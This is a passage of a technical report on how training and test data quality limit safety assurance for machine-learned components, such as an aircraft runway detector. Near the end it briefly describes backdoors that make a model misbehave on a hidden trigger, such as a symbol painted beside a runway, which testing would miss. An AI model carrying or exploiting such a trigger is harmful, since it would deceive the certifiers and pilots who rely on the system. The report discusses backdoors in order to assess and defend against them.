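Small differences between the scores mean little. In one case, adding slight heading errors to labels that were already distorted raised the score from 42.1 to 43.3, probably by chance. The result with half the labels distorted may be too optimistic for real recordings. Cars lose satellite signals mainly in tunnels and among tall buildings, so wrong labels are concentrated there, and correct labels from open roads may not help much in those places.

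Missing labels affect the network differently, because training treats an unlabelled object as background and penalises the network for detecting it. In the controlled comparison by Bougacha and colleagues described earlier, the detector trained without labels for runways just outside the operational design domain (ODD) found far fewer of those runways than the detector trained with them.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, found the same pattern in KITTI, a well-known driving dataset. Their more thorough annotation raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels but 27.3 against the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, a general detector not adapted to KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. RT-DETR-L had apparently learned which objects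 KITTI's annotators leave out.

Some of those omissions were deliberate, because KITTI marks certain regions as areas to ignore. Most of the missing objects were small or hard to classify. Counting only clear objects at least 40 pixels high reduces the number of missing labels from 22,710 to 961. That lower count offers little reassurance about the runway detector, because a runway three nautical miles away is only about 11 pixels wide. The scores above come from detectors trained on the original labels, so they don't show how much training on better labels would help. In preliminary experiments, Penquitt and colleagues trained detectors on labels that record how far annotators disagreed, which slightly improved how well the detectors' confidence matched human judgement.

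Correcting labels does not always improve a model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) studies a task unrelated to safety, predicting which apps Google will remove from its store. The researchers used three methods to find suspicious labels and reversed those that all three flagged. The probability that the model ranked a removed app above one that stayed went from 0.7941 to 0.7935. An earlier version of the experiment had shown a small gain, which disappeared once the researchers fixed a leak between their datasets. Because the labels were only suspected of being wrong, some of the reversals may have introduced errors.

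### Missing conditions

Rare conditions have little influence on an average. Suppose 1% of training images have low sun and the detector misses 30% of them. Halving that miss rate lowers the overall rate by 0.15 percentage points. Lowering the miss rate on all the other images by about 0.15 points has the same effect on the overall rate, even though the low-sun improvement matters far more to a pilot landing into the sun. If a network can't do both, training it to minimise the overall rate doesn't favour the low-sun improvement.

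When a condition is missing from the training data, training does not directly constrain how the network behaves in that condition. The network may still do well if the new images resemble familiar ones. When it does badly, the failures cluster in that condition, so developers can find them by breaking down test results by condition, if the test data include that condition.

Dangerous events sometimes prevent their own recording. In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study, a product owner who worked with vehicle fleet data said that the most severe crashes destroy the car's recording hardware. The resulting dataset can look complete and trustworthy but contain none of the crashes that matter most. Recording more cars with the same hardware would not fill this gap.

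Developers can also give rare cases more weight, but this does not always work. Galibert and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with unbalanced data for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system described earlier. Neither clearly improved how well the network handled new inputs.

### Duplicates

A duplicate in the training set gives one example extra weight. The effect is usually small unless the copies are numerous or concentrated in one condition. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, looked at objects that two cameras on the same car both see. They removed the label for the less complete view and retrained a detector. On a 0-to-1 scale, its score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 in the best case, on a subset of only 404 frames from the nuScenes dataset, but did not improve for several other pairs of cameras.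 On the much larger Argoverse 2 dataset, removing between 4.1% and 8.6% of the labels left the score near 0.64. Deleting a label is also risky if the object stays in the image, because training may then treat it as background.

Copies shared between the training and test data are more serious, because a model can score well by memorising them. The clearest measurement comes from *R+R* (Yadav and Wilson, 2025), which examined VulRepair, a model that repairs security flaws in programs and has a reported accuracy of 44%. After they removed repeats within each set, 796 of the 1,615 test samples also appeared in the training data. Accuracy fell to 9% when they removed the shared samples from the training set and retrained the model, and to 13% when they removed them from the test set instead. If the model can solve 13% of the samples that aren't shared, it must have solved roughly three quarters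 of the shared ones to reach 44%.

Yadav and Wilson became suspicious when they looked at individual repairs and found that some required information that appeared only in the corrected code. The dataset had already received a badge that is supposed to require an independent audit, so an assessor can't take such a badge as proof that somebody checked for duplicates.

Training and test data that cover the same streets have a similar effect. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found that 89.6% of test samples in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving systems, lay within four metres of a training sample, and concluded that this overlap inflates scores. A network can memorise how to drive through a particular roundabout, so this can happen even when the images differ.

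### Accidental correlations

A network can learn the wrong rule even from a dataset with no wrong labels or duplicates. Adelard gives the example of a network meant to find anomalies in X-ray images. If most of the positive examples come from one hospital whose name is printed on its images, the network may learn to detect the name.

Suppose hospital A supplies 900 diseased and 100 healthy cases, hospital B supplies the reverse, and each image has the hospital's name printed on it. A network that answers "diseased" whenever it finds hospital A's name, and "healthy" otherwise, is right 90% of the time. The name looks the same in every image, while a tumour may be faint and differently shaped each time, so the network can learn to recognise the name more easily than the tumour. At a third hospital with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, it would call every patient healthy and be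 right half the time.

This is called shortcut learning, which means relying on a correlation that holds in the data but has no causal connection to the right answer. Adelard treats it more broadly as overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and fails on new data. Ordinary overfitting causes errors on new images from the same source, but the hospital rule would keep working on them.

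Developers can test for a suspected shortcut by changing only the suspicious feature. They could erase the hospital's name from the X-rays, or the white edge lines from pictures of runways, and see whether the system's answers change. They can also collect data that break the correlation. If each hospital supplied 500 diseased and 500 healthy cases, its name would no longer help to predict the label.

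Both methods require somebody to suspect the shortcut first. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes techniques that highlight the parts of an image that led to an answer, or the training examples that influenced it. These can reveal shortcuts that nobody anticipated, but inspecting the results takes people a lot of work. Other techniques are designed to learn only causal relationships. They often need data from controlled interventions, such as pictures of the same runway before and after repainting, and such data may be hard to obtain for safety-critical systems.

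### Synthetic data that differ from real data

Simulators create correlations of their own. If a simulator draws every runway with the same clean texture, the texture becomes a reliable sign of a runway during training, and a detector may depend on it.

How well Bougacha and colleagues' detectors, described earlier, transferred to other images depended on the source of their training images. The detector trained only on X-Plane transferred poorly, but those trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps did reasonably well on each other's images, probably because both services drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Of the detectors trained on a single source, the Google Earth one transferred best. Google Earth combines satellite pictures with three-dimensional buildings, so it shares features with both the maps and the simulators.

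Adding a source usually helped, but the detector trained without Google Earth images did better on Flight Simulator images than the one trained on all five sources. The combined training set presumably contained more images than any single source, so some of its advantage may come from quantity rather than variety.

Adelard warns that even the most detailed simulation leaves things out, and that nobody can predict how small differences in the data will change the trained model. It considers simulated data more defensible as a way to fill known gaps in real data than as the only source. For the runway detector, simulation could supply rare combinations of approach angle and light, while real flights would show whether the detector works with an actual camera.

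### Why no formula leads from data quality to behaviour

An assessor can't calculate a trained system's failure rate from just the rate of label errors and the coverage of each condition. The experiments above suggest why, since the same two-metre error did very different amounts of damage depending on how it affected the car's heading.

The effect of the same low-quality data also depends on the model. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, which tested 15 algorithms on tables of data. They degraded one of six quality attributes at a time, in the training data, the test data or both. Empty cells caused problems for every type of task, while duplicates and inconsistent spellings tended to matter less. These results don't transfer directly to images. The errors were artificial, and "completeness" in the study means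 having few empty cells, not covering all the conditions in an ODD.

Learning theory does offer general formulas, called generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest applies to a set of H possible networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the set satisfies

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

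where N is the number of independent training examples. The more networks training can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the examples by luck, so the bound gets weaker as H grows.

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can have 2^(32,000,000) different combinations of weight values, so ln H is about 22.2 million. With 100,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the term under the root is about 111 and its square root is about 10.5. Even if the network makes no mistakes in training, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1,050% on its error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to 1% would take about 111 billion independent images.

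The same formula is more informative for tiny models. With 100 eight-bit weights and the same number of images, the added term is about five percentage points. This is a meaningful limit, but still hundreds of times too loose for the target of one failure in 10,000 approaches.

Researchers have developed tighter bounds, and Galibert and colleagues tested several on aviation tasks. They obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used them to choose between models could pick the worse one. Even so, EASA (2024) lists "quantifiable generalisation guarantees" among its objectives for developers, who must then check the predicted bounds against test data.

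A tighter bound would still leave out most of what makes a dataset good or bad. The formula above includes only one property of the data, N. If every label marks the wrong threshold, the formula limits only how often the detector will disagree with labels that are wrong in the same way. The formula also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The National Academies note that algorithms and theory built on this assumption break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

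### Models that fit the same data but behave differently

Training data often leave several rules equally well supported, a problem known as underspecification. A model with only two weights is enough to show it. Let x₁ be 1 if white edge lines are visible in an image and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the pavement stands out from the ground and 0 if not. The model calculates

score = a·x₁ + b·x₂

and reports a runway if the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose every runway in the training data has both features and every other image has neither. The target score is 1 for runways and 0 otherwise, so any weights with a + b = 1 fit the data perfectly.

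The starting values determine which weights training produces. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a and b by the same amount at each step in this example. If a starts at 0.6 and b at 0, training ends at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Both models make no errors on test images from well-kept airports, but they differ on a runway with worn paint, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The first model scores it 0.2 and misses it, while the second scores it 0.8 and reports it.

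Real networks have millions of weights, which developers usually set to random values before presenting the training examples in random order. Adelard notes that the order alone can significantly affect the resulting model. Yadav and Wilson therefore trained their models several times from different random starting points and averaged the results. This is good research practice, but an aircraft carries only one of those models, and that model may behave very differently from the average on worn paint.

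EASA also asks for evidence that developers can reproduce their training process. Fixing the random choices made during training can make a run repeatable, which helps with record-keeping and investigations. But repeatability does not show that the resulting model is the right one among those that fit the data.

### What retraining changes

Suppose the developers discover that the first of the two models misses runways with worn paint, so they add images of such runways to the training data and train again. The only weights that now fit all the data are a = 0 and b = 1, so the new model finds worn runways. But it misses a pale concrete runway in a desert, where the edge lines are visible but the pavement blends into the sand. The new model gives this runway a score of 0, whereas the old model gave it 0.8 and reported it, even though the developers did not add, remove or change any images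 of that kind.

A better average can hide changes like this. If a retrained detector misses 90 of 10,000 test images instead of 100, it may have corrected ten mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 60 and made 50 new ones. An assessor should ask for the images on which the old and new versions disagree and the conditions in which those disagreements occur. This comparison would still miss the desert runway case if the test data contained nothing like it.

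Because of such side effects, Adelard wants all the tests repeated after every retraining. Changes outside the network can also make the existing data unsuitable. For example, a new camera that reproduces colours differently may require new training and test data.

### More data or better-chosen data?

Simply collecting more data can be reasonable because random label errors tend to cancel out, more flights cover more kinds of weather, and developers don't have to guess what is missing. Yadav and Wilson found that their models did better after training on a larger collection of bug fixes with duplicates removed.

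Adding training data brings diminishing returns, as Adelard points out. Suppose each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by a fifth. Halving the error rate then takes about nine times as much data, and reducing it a hundredfold takes about 1.6 million times as much. Extra data of the same kind also don't correct consistent errors. If every annotator marks displaced thresholds wrongly, or every flight goes to an airport with fresh runway paint, more of the same data will repeat the problem.

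Targeted collection is far more efficient once developers know what they need, as in the earlier example of low sun and displaced thresholds. But it can create new correlations. If all the low-sun flights go to one airport, the detector may learn to handle low sun only in that landscape. To avoid this, the developers would need to spread the flights over several airports and fly to the same airports in ordinary light.

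The case for targeted data collection is stronger for safety-critical systems because the dangerous conditions are often rare and a hazard analysis can identify many of them in advance. Broad collection is still needed to find the conditions the analysis missed.

### Building on a model with unknown training data

Many developers start with a general model that another organisation has pre-trained on a very large dataset, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples from their own application. According to Adelard, most commercial uses of machine learning work this way. Fine-tuning usually gives better performance than starting from random weights, especially when the developers have few examples of their own.

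The integrator may know nothing about the original data and so be unable to apply most of the checks described so far. A developer could verify that the fine-tuning images include low sun and correct thresholds, but could not check whether the earlier data taught the model to associate runways with fresh paint. Fine-tuning may not remove that association if the new images never contradict it.

The integrator also can't be sure that the test data are new to the model. Yadav and Wilson could check this for another program-repair system because its pre-training data were available, and they found 511 of its test samples in those data. With a closed model, the same overlap would raise the score, but nobody could detect it. Runway pictures from public websites carry this risk, while unpublished images from the developer's own recent flights should avoid it.

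Adelard also raises the possibility of backdoors, which make a model misbehave under specific circumstances and can arise by accident or through an attack. For example, if the trigger is a particular symbol painted beside a runway and no test image contains it, testing will not reveal the backdoor.

Instead of full access to the training data, Adelard asks for enough detail about the data and the original ODD to show that both are relevant to the new application. Developers should also take the usual precautions for third-party components. Successful use in similar tasks can add some confidence, but a model that recognises cars well in street photographs may still be poor at finding a distant runway through a particular camera.

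Adelard accepts that a pre-trained model can be justified when its better performance outweighs these risks, particularly in lower-hazard applications where building an equivalent model from scratch would take disproportionate effort. That argument is weaker for the runway detector, because its failures can contribute to hazardous outcomes. Its developers could train a second model using only data they control and compare the two. If the pre-trained model were only slightly better, the second would be easier to justify because its training data are known.

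## How much can a test dataset prove?

Test data limit what developers can claim about a detector. Nine test landings can't show that a detector is excellent, even if it is. The hazard table described earlier allows one missed runway in 10,000 approaches, and a short calculation gives the number of test approaches needed to support that figure.

### Counting approaches without a failure

Suppose a detector misses the runway on a share p of approaches. If the approaches are independent, it gets through n of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers need an n large enough that a detector with an unacceptable p would rarely get through. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means no more than 5% of the time:

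(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻⁴, this is 29,956 approaches at 95% confidence and 46,050 at 99%. When p is small, 95% confidence requires about 3/p trials (the rule of three). According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser-based object detection for cars, more elaborate tests need at least as many trials unless they add assumptions about how failures are distributed.

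The 95% is the chance that the test rejects a detector that fails on exactly one approach in 10,000. The chance that a detector that has passed meets the target may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

Even a good detector may not pass the test. One that fails once in 100,000 approaches, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956. Developers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the test then needs about 47,400 approaches. They can't start with the shorter test and extend it after a failure, because a detector exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

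For tests that expect several failures, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses an approximation. If a share p̂ of n cases fail, the true rate lies within about

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂/n)

at 95% confidence. The paper intends this for large samples, and at very low failure rates even 80,000 cases may not be enough. With four failures in 80,000, the approximation gives an upper limit of 0.99 × 10⁻⁴, just inside the target. An exact calculation gives 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, which is outside it.

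### What the strictest targets would take

The number of trials grows in proportion as the tolerated failure rate falls:

| Tolerated failure rate | Example | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Loosest limit for SIL 1, per demand | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Loosest limit for SIL 3, per demand | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Missed runway, per approach | 29,956 | 46,050 |
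| 1 in 10 million | Wrong location, per approach | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 in a billion | Wrong pitch angle, per approach | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Durand and colleagues mention that Xwing's cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week. At 400 approaches a week, it would take about 75 weeks to fly 29,956 approaches and more than 1,400 years to fly 30 million.

For a function that runs continuously, each hour of operation counts as a trial. At the loosest limit for SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the rule of three requires 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 machines running for a year. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give this figure for software with a record of use, along with three million hours for SIL 1. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the SIL 1 figure uses the strictest limit of its range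 and the SIL 4 figure uses the loosest. They add that such totals are hard to reach in practice. At the highest levels, a test dataset can therefore reveal faults but can't show that failures are rare enough.

### What counts as one trial?

The formula assumes independent trials, but Durand and colleagues' 3,488 real test images came from nine flights. If a detector gets every image right and each image counts as an independent trial, the test supports a failure rate below 0.086% per image at 95% confidence. If each flight counts as one approach, the test supports only a failure rate below 28% per approach.

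For estimating an average error rate, survey statisticians have a formula for cases between these extremes:

effective number of images = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of images, m the number per flight, and ρ the correlation between errors on two images from the same flight. With about 388 images per flight and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,488 images are worth about 88 independent ones. Recording at 20 images a second instead of ten would double N and leave the result almost unchanged.

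*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* shows how much can depend on this assumption. Its detector looks for "no entry" signs on an airport's taxiways and has to recognise a sign in at least six of 12 successive images. If misses are independent and the detector misses 10% of images, it overlooks about one sign in 20,000. If it always recognises a sign in either all 12 images or none, it overlooks one in ten. The paper acknowledges that successive images are not independent, so it uses the assumption to set requirements but rules it out for verifying them.

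Even whole landing approaches can be statistically dependent. Thirty thousand landings at one airport provide little evidence about performance at any other, and ten landings on the same evening take place in similar sunlight. An assessor should ask what could make several trials fail together and avoid counting those trials as independent.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate the lowest confidence compatible with an assessor's stated prior beliefs. If the assessor is not certain that trials are independent, this worst-case confidence at first rises as failure-free trials accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean that failures are rare, or that they come in clusters and conditions have so far been favourable. An assessor with evidence against long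 clusters could rule out the decline, but more trials under the same conditions can't resolve the doubt about independence.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A test compares the detector's answers with labels, so label errors distort the score. Take a test with two possible answers, "runway" and "no runway", in which a random 1% of labels are wrong. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 cases disagrees with the label when exactly one of the two is wrong:

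0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 1.01%

Label errors alone would give a perfect model a measured failure rate of 1.00%, which makes the tested model's own errors hard to detect. In 29,956 trials, the developers would see about 303 apparent failures, of which three would be real. No detector could realistically pass a test that allows no failures with such labels.

If the label errors are random, the remedy takes fairly little work. Reviewers need to recheck only the 303 disagreements, because a random label error will almost never coincide with one of the model's three mistakes. Rechecking disagreements doesn't catch consistent errors, such as the wrongly marked thresholds described earlier, because the detector's output matches the labels and nobody rechecks those images. Adelard similarly argues that when developers create test data by splitting one dataset, the test data can show that the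 model fits the dataset but won't expose a defect that both parts share.

Real test sets often have more than 1% of their labels wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Software flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five people then reviewed each flagged example or, for the two largest datasets, each example in a sample of those flagged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

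On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000, or 5.8%. These are minimum estimates, because nobody reviewed the labels that the software did not flag.

Most of the errors were systematic mislabelling rather than random noise, so the easy remedy would miss some of them. Most reviewers agreed on the software's suggested alternative for only 1,428 of ImageNet's wrong labels. In the other cases, they saw both the labelled object and the suggested one, saw neither, or could not agree. A test set can't give a meaningful error rate for images whose correct answer is unsettled.

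Label errors can also favour the wrong model. On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and did worse once people had corrected the labels. The corrections did not change the models' overall ranking, but Northcutt and colleagues calculate that the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by 6%.

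More recent work suggests that the problem persists in driving data. Penquitt and colleagues' re-annotation of KITTI (described earlier) added 60% more objects, though some of the original omissions were deliberate. None of these datasets was built to certify a safety-critical product, and careful developers should do better. But to support a target of 10⁻⁴, they would need either labels about a thousand times more accurate than ImageNet's, or a review of every disagreement plus an independent check for consistent errors.

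### The wrong mix of conditions

Suppose a version of the runway detector works by day and night, with a failure rate of 0.01% by day and 2% by night. On a test set with 1% night images, its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.03%.

An operator that does 20% of its flying at night would see

0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 0.41%,

almost 14 times as much. The detector and the labels are the same in both cases.

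The developers may not notice the weakness. A test set of 10,000 images contains only 100 taken at night, and even if the images are independent, the detector has a 13% chance of getting all 100 right.

Testing each condition separately exposes such differences. Sahu and Carlan (2024) tried this on a stop-sign detector in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*. The detector missed 3.33% of signs in a standard test set and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow. They also tested a network that marks the pixels belonging to railway tracks. Its test set covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, such as a car and a traffic light in the same scene, but had no fog. Artificial fog lowered the network's score for overlap with the correct pixels from 57.68% to 43.87%.

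The 99.7% coverage figure looked reassuring only because fog was not on the list of conditions. Sahu and Carlan did not compare their artificial snow and fog with real weather, so the results show where to look for weaknesses but don't predict failure rates on a snowy road.

Testing each condition separately takes far more data if every condition has to meet the full target. Day and night would each need 29,956 failure-free approaches, and the 390,625 combinations of conditions counted earlier would need about 11.7 billion in total. Developers can reduce the number of approaches needed by setting a looser target for rare conditions. If 1% of approaches take place at night, a night failure rate of 0.5% adds only 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate, and 598 failure-free night approaches are enough to support that night rate at 95% confidence. A pilot landing at night would still face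 a 0.5% failure rate, so developers have to establish in the hazard analysis whether that is acceptable.

Reweighting the existing results by how often each condition occurs in operation, as described earlier, takes less work. For the operator above, the 100 night images would count for 20% of the result instead of 1%. This corrects the average but increases the effect of chance on it. Two failures among 100 independent night images are compatible with a night failure rate from 0.24% to 7%, which puts the operator's overall rate between about 0.06% and 1.4%. With 2,000 night images and 40 failures, the range for the overall rate narrows to between 0.29% and 0.55%.

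Developers can plan for this through importance sampling, which means testing more cases where they expect failures and giving each of those cases a smaller weight. This saves many trials when they know where the failures are, but it doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to include.

### Using the same test more than once

The calculation also assumes that the developers test one finished detector once. Suppose a team tries 20 versions, each of which fails on exactly one approach in 10,000, and the results are independent. Each version has a 5% chance of passing the test of 29,956 approaches, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team keeps a version that passed and reports only that result, the claim of 95% confidence is false.

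The problem is worse when developers use the results to adjust the system. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who calibrate a system's parameters to pass a failure-free test. Developers of a runway detector, for example, could lower the threshold for reporting a runway until the detector finds every runway in the test set. The threshold then suits those particular images, and the detector may report more runways that don't exist.

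A sealed certification set prevents much of this. Durand and colleagues propose an access policy in which a certification team keeps part of the data from every collection campaign and releases the rest to the developers. The developers hand over a finished model, and the certification team tests it on the sealed data and returns the results. Version records let an assessor check that no sealed image was used in development.

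A sealed test dataset gives weaker evidence each time developers receive results from it. If the certification team reveals only "pass" or "fail", it can allow for repeated attempts by making the test stricter. To keep the overall chance of passing an inadequate detector below 5% across 20 attempts, the team must limit the chance on each attempt to 0.25%. Each attempt then requires 59,912 failure-free approaches, about twice as many as if only one attempt were allowed. Durand and colleagues suggest that the team also describe the kinds of failures it saw. This helps developers improve the detector, but the guarantee no longer holds, so the final version needs fresh test data.

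A sealed test set can still share runways with the training data. Durand and colleagues deliberately trained on all 65 airports that Xwing's airline served, and call this "healthy" overfitting. This is reasonable for an aircraft that lands only at those airports, because the detector will be used on the same runways. But the test result doesn't apply to a new airport, and may no longer apply to one of the 65 after construction work.

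### How much simulation can add

A simulator can produce 30,000 approaches far more cheaply than an airline can fly them. The results are useful only to the extent that the detector behaves in the same way in the simulator as in the air:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + gap

The gap is the share of approaches on which the detector fails in reality but succeeds in a simulation of the same approach. If the developers recreate 299 real approaches in the simulator and find no such case, they can claim with 95% confidence that the gap is below 1%. Even a million failure-free simulated approaches would then support only a claim that the real failure rate is below about 1%, because the bound on that rate includes the bound on the gap. Showing by the same method that the gap is below 10⁻⁴ would take 29,956 real approaches, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

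Developers can learn more from each flight by comparing simulated and real corner errors measured in pixels, not just successes and failures. If the errors match closely throughout, the simulator is more credible. But to extend that agreement to rare failures, developers have to assume something about how the errors behave in cases nobody has compared.

Simulation is more useful for choosing which test flights to make. Durand and colleagues' search algorithm found a boundary between success and failure, and they suggest flying a few approaches near it to check both the boundary and the simulator. Developers learn more from a mistake there than from another success in easy conditions.

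### Evidence gathered in operation

Developers can also run the detector on regular flights without showing its output to the pilot. This provides real images in roughly the right mix, and the detector's failures harm nobody. Someone still has to establish the correct answer for every approach, but accurate position records make this fairly easy for a runway detector.

Labelling test data is harder when the system intervenes. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor can stop a car's planned manoeuvre. If it makes the car brake and no accident follows, analysts can't tell from the record whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and the answer depends on their model of the other drivers. Salako and Muhammad leave uncertainty about such labels out of their calculations.

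They do calculate how many failure-free decisions it takes to make up for a single failure. In an illustrative case, a monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence in the worst case, an assessor who accounts for the type of failure needs about ten trillion more failure-free decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores the type. With weaker prior evidence about each type, no number is enough. These figures are far beyond any real record, but they support the recommendation that operators record whether each failure was a missed danger or a false alarm.

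Operating evidence also applies to one version of the software in one environment. A team that releases a retrained detector every 13 weeks would collect only 5,200 approaches per version at 400 a week. Without a failure, they support a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the target. To carry evidence over from an older version, the developers need an argument that the new one is at least as safe. (How engineers make such arguments for conventional software is a separate subject.)

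### Can a systematic error have a failure rate?

All these calculations assign a failure probability to a detector that always produces the same output for the same image. Engineers disagree about whether that probability belongs in a SIL calculation with the failure rates of relays and valves.

Braband, of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, regard machine learning models as statistical models, whose answers are wrong with some probability. They argue that an assessor should therefore count this probability towards the limit on dangerous random failures, in addition to carrying out the normal assessment.

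For a SIL 1 function that may fail on one demand in ten, one proposal is to allocate 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI. Half of the AI's share covers wrong classifications, calculated with pessimistic values for the model's parameters, and the other half covers the chance that the true values are even worse. At SIL 4, where the whole budget is 10⁻⁴, the same even split would leave the AI 5 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 59,914 failure-free demands.

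Their worked example sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement that follows a known bell curve for each class. They call the example academic, and note that even this case leads to complicated mathematics. A camera image has no such known distribution, so the method can't yet produce a number for a runway detector. Where the calculation can't be done, they recommend a simpler conventional system that checks every dangerous decision.

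The objection is that software failures are systematic rather than random, and the standards assign no rate to systematic failures. The difference matters when engineers combine components. If two relays each fail on one demand in 100, independently of each other, both fail on one in 10,000. But if a network misses one runway in 100, a second copy misses the same runways, so the pair still fails on one in 100. Adelard warns that a single fault can make identical AI systems all fail. Training each copy on the data in a different order has unpredictable effects, and it won't help if the training data are wrong.

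*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* accepts that a fixed network's errors are systematic but places them in a fault tree as if they were random. The paper argues that requirements derived this way meet the safety target by construction, but that holds only if the network's errors on different images are independent.

Adelard's report for the ONR also treats failures as random, because in practice nobody can list the inputs that cause them. It does not conclude that the usual reliability methods will then work, because many of them trace a system failure to the failure of a particular part, which is not feasible inside a large network. Adelard thinks that in many cases no amount of testing is likely to give as much confidence in an AI component as engineers expect of conventional software. It also advises against relying on the confidence scores that some models attach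 to their answers, because there is little evidence that answers scored at 99% are right 99% of the time.

Braband and Schäbe's approach is defensible for a single component used in a stated mix of conditions. Hardware failure rates also assume a stated environment, such as a range of temperatures. But the resulting failure rate applies only to that mix. An assessor can multiply it by another component's failure rate only if different conditions cause the two to fail, as with the camera and satellite navigation.

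## What carries over from safety-critical systems without AI?

Tests alone could not establish the strictest failure rates for conventional systems either. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers examine the design and construction until they have good reason to believe that the system contains few or no faults, after which a feasible amount of testing adds the remaining confidence. Most conventional practices depend on this kind of knowledge. A practice carries over to a learned component only if the knowledge it depends on is also available for that component.

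### Certified data

Conventional safety-critical systems have long depended on data. The landing system's position software, for example, reads each runway's width from an airport database. The aviation standard DO-200B (ED-76A in Europe) governs how suppliers process such data.

Picard and colleagues divide the standard's requirements into three groups. Data quality requirements cover properties such as accuracy, completeness, traceability and protection against corruption. Processing requirements cover procedures, version control, staff competence, software tools and cybersecurity. Quality management requirements cover the reviews and audits that check compliance with the other two groups. A supplier can comply and still deliver a wrong width, because the standard covers only what happens to the data after measurement.

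The railway software standard EN 50128 has similar rules for the data that adapt a program to a particular stretch of track. The data must be complete, correct and compatible with each other and with the program. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard highly recommends formal proof. Software can prove, for instance, that a train can get from any area in the recorded track layout to any other, and the proof would fail if an engineer had left out a connection.

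These methods work partly because it is easy to specify what the data should contain. A database might have to include every runway and taxiway in France, which anyone can check against an official list. The program code also limits how errors in the data affect the results. In the earlier example, a recorded width that was 50% too large made the calculated distance 50% too large. A reviewer can tell from the formula in the code that this error doesn't affect the results for any other runway.

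Training data have no such limit. Picard and colleagues compare training data to the binary code in a conventional program, because the data largely determine how the system behaves. A wrong label slightly changes weights that the network uses for every image, and nobody can calculate which results it will affect. The completeness of the data also becomes a statistical question, because the camera could deliver infinitely many images.

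*Safety Critical Integrity Assurance in Large Datasets* (Hessami and Sutherland, 2020) gives another reason why the old approach fails, which is that engineers could prove configuration data correct only because the datasets were small, and such checking becomes less and less useful at the scale of AI. For the runway detector, the larger problem is probably that a network can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. Checking the labels would be expensive but possible, since one person spending a minute per image could check the 110,000 images of LARD 2.0 in about a working year.

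The processing requirements carry over almost unchanged. Version control and protection against corruption work for image files as well as for runway widths, and would catch the error if a conversion program attached each label to the next image in the folder.

### Claims from operating experience

Engineers can also support a safety claim with a component's record in service. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), regulators and technical advisers from nine countries accept that convincing operating experience may support the case for existing software. Such experience supplements evidence about the product, its development process and the competence of the staff.

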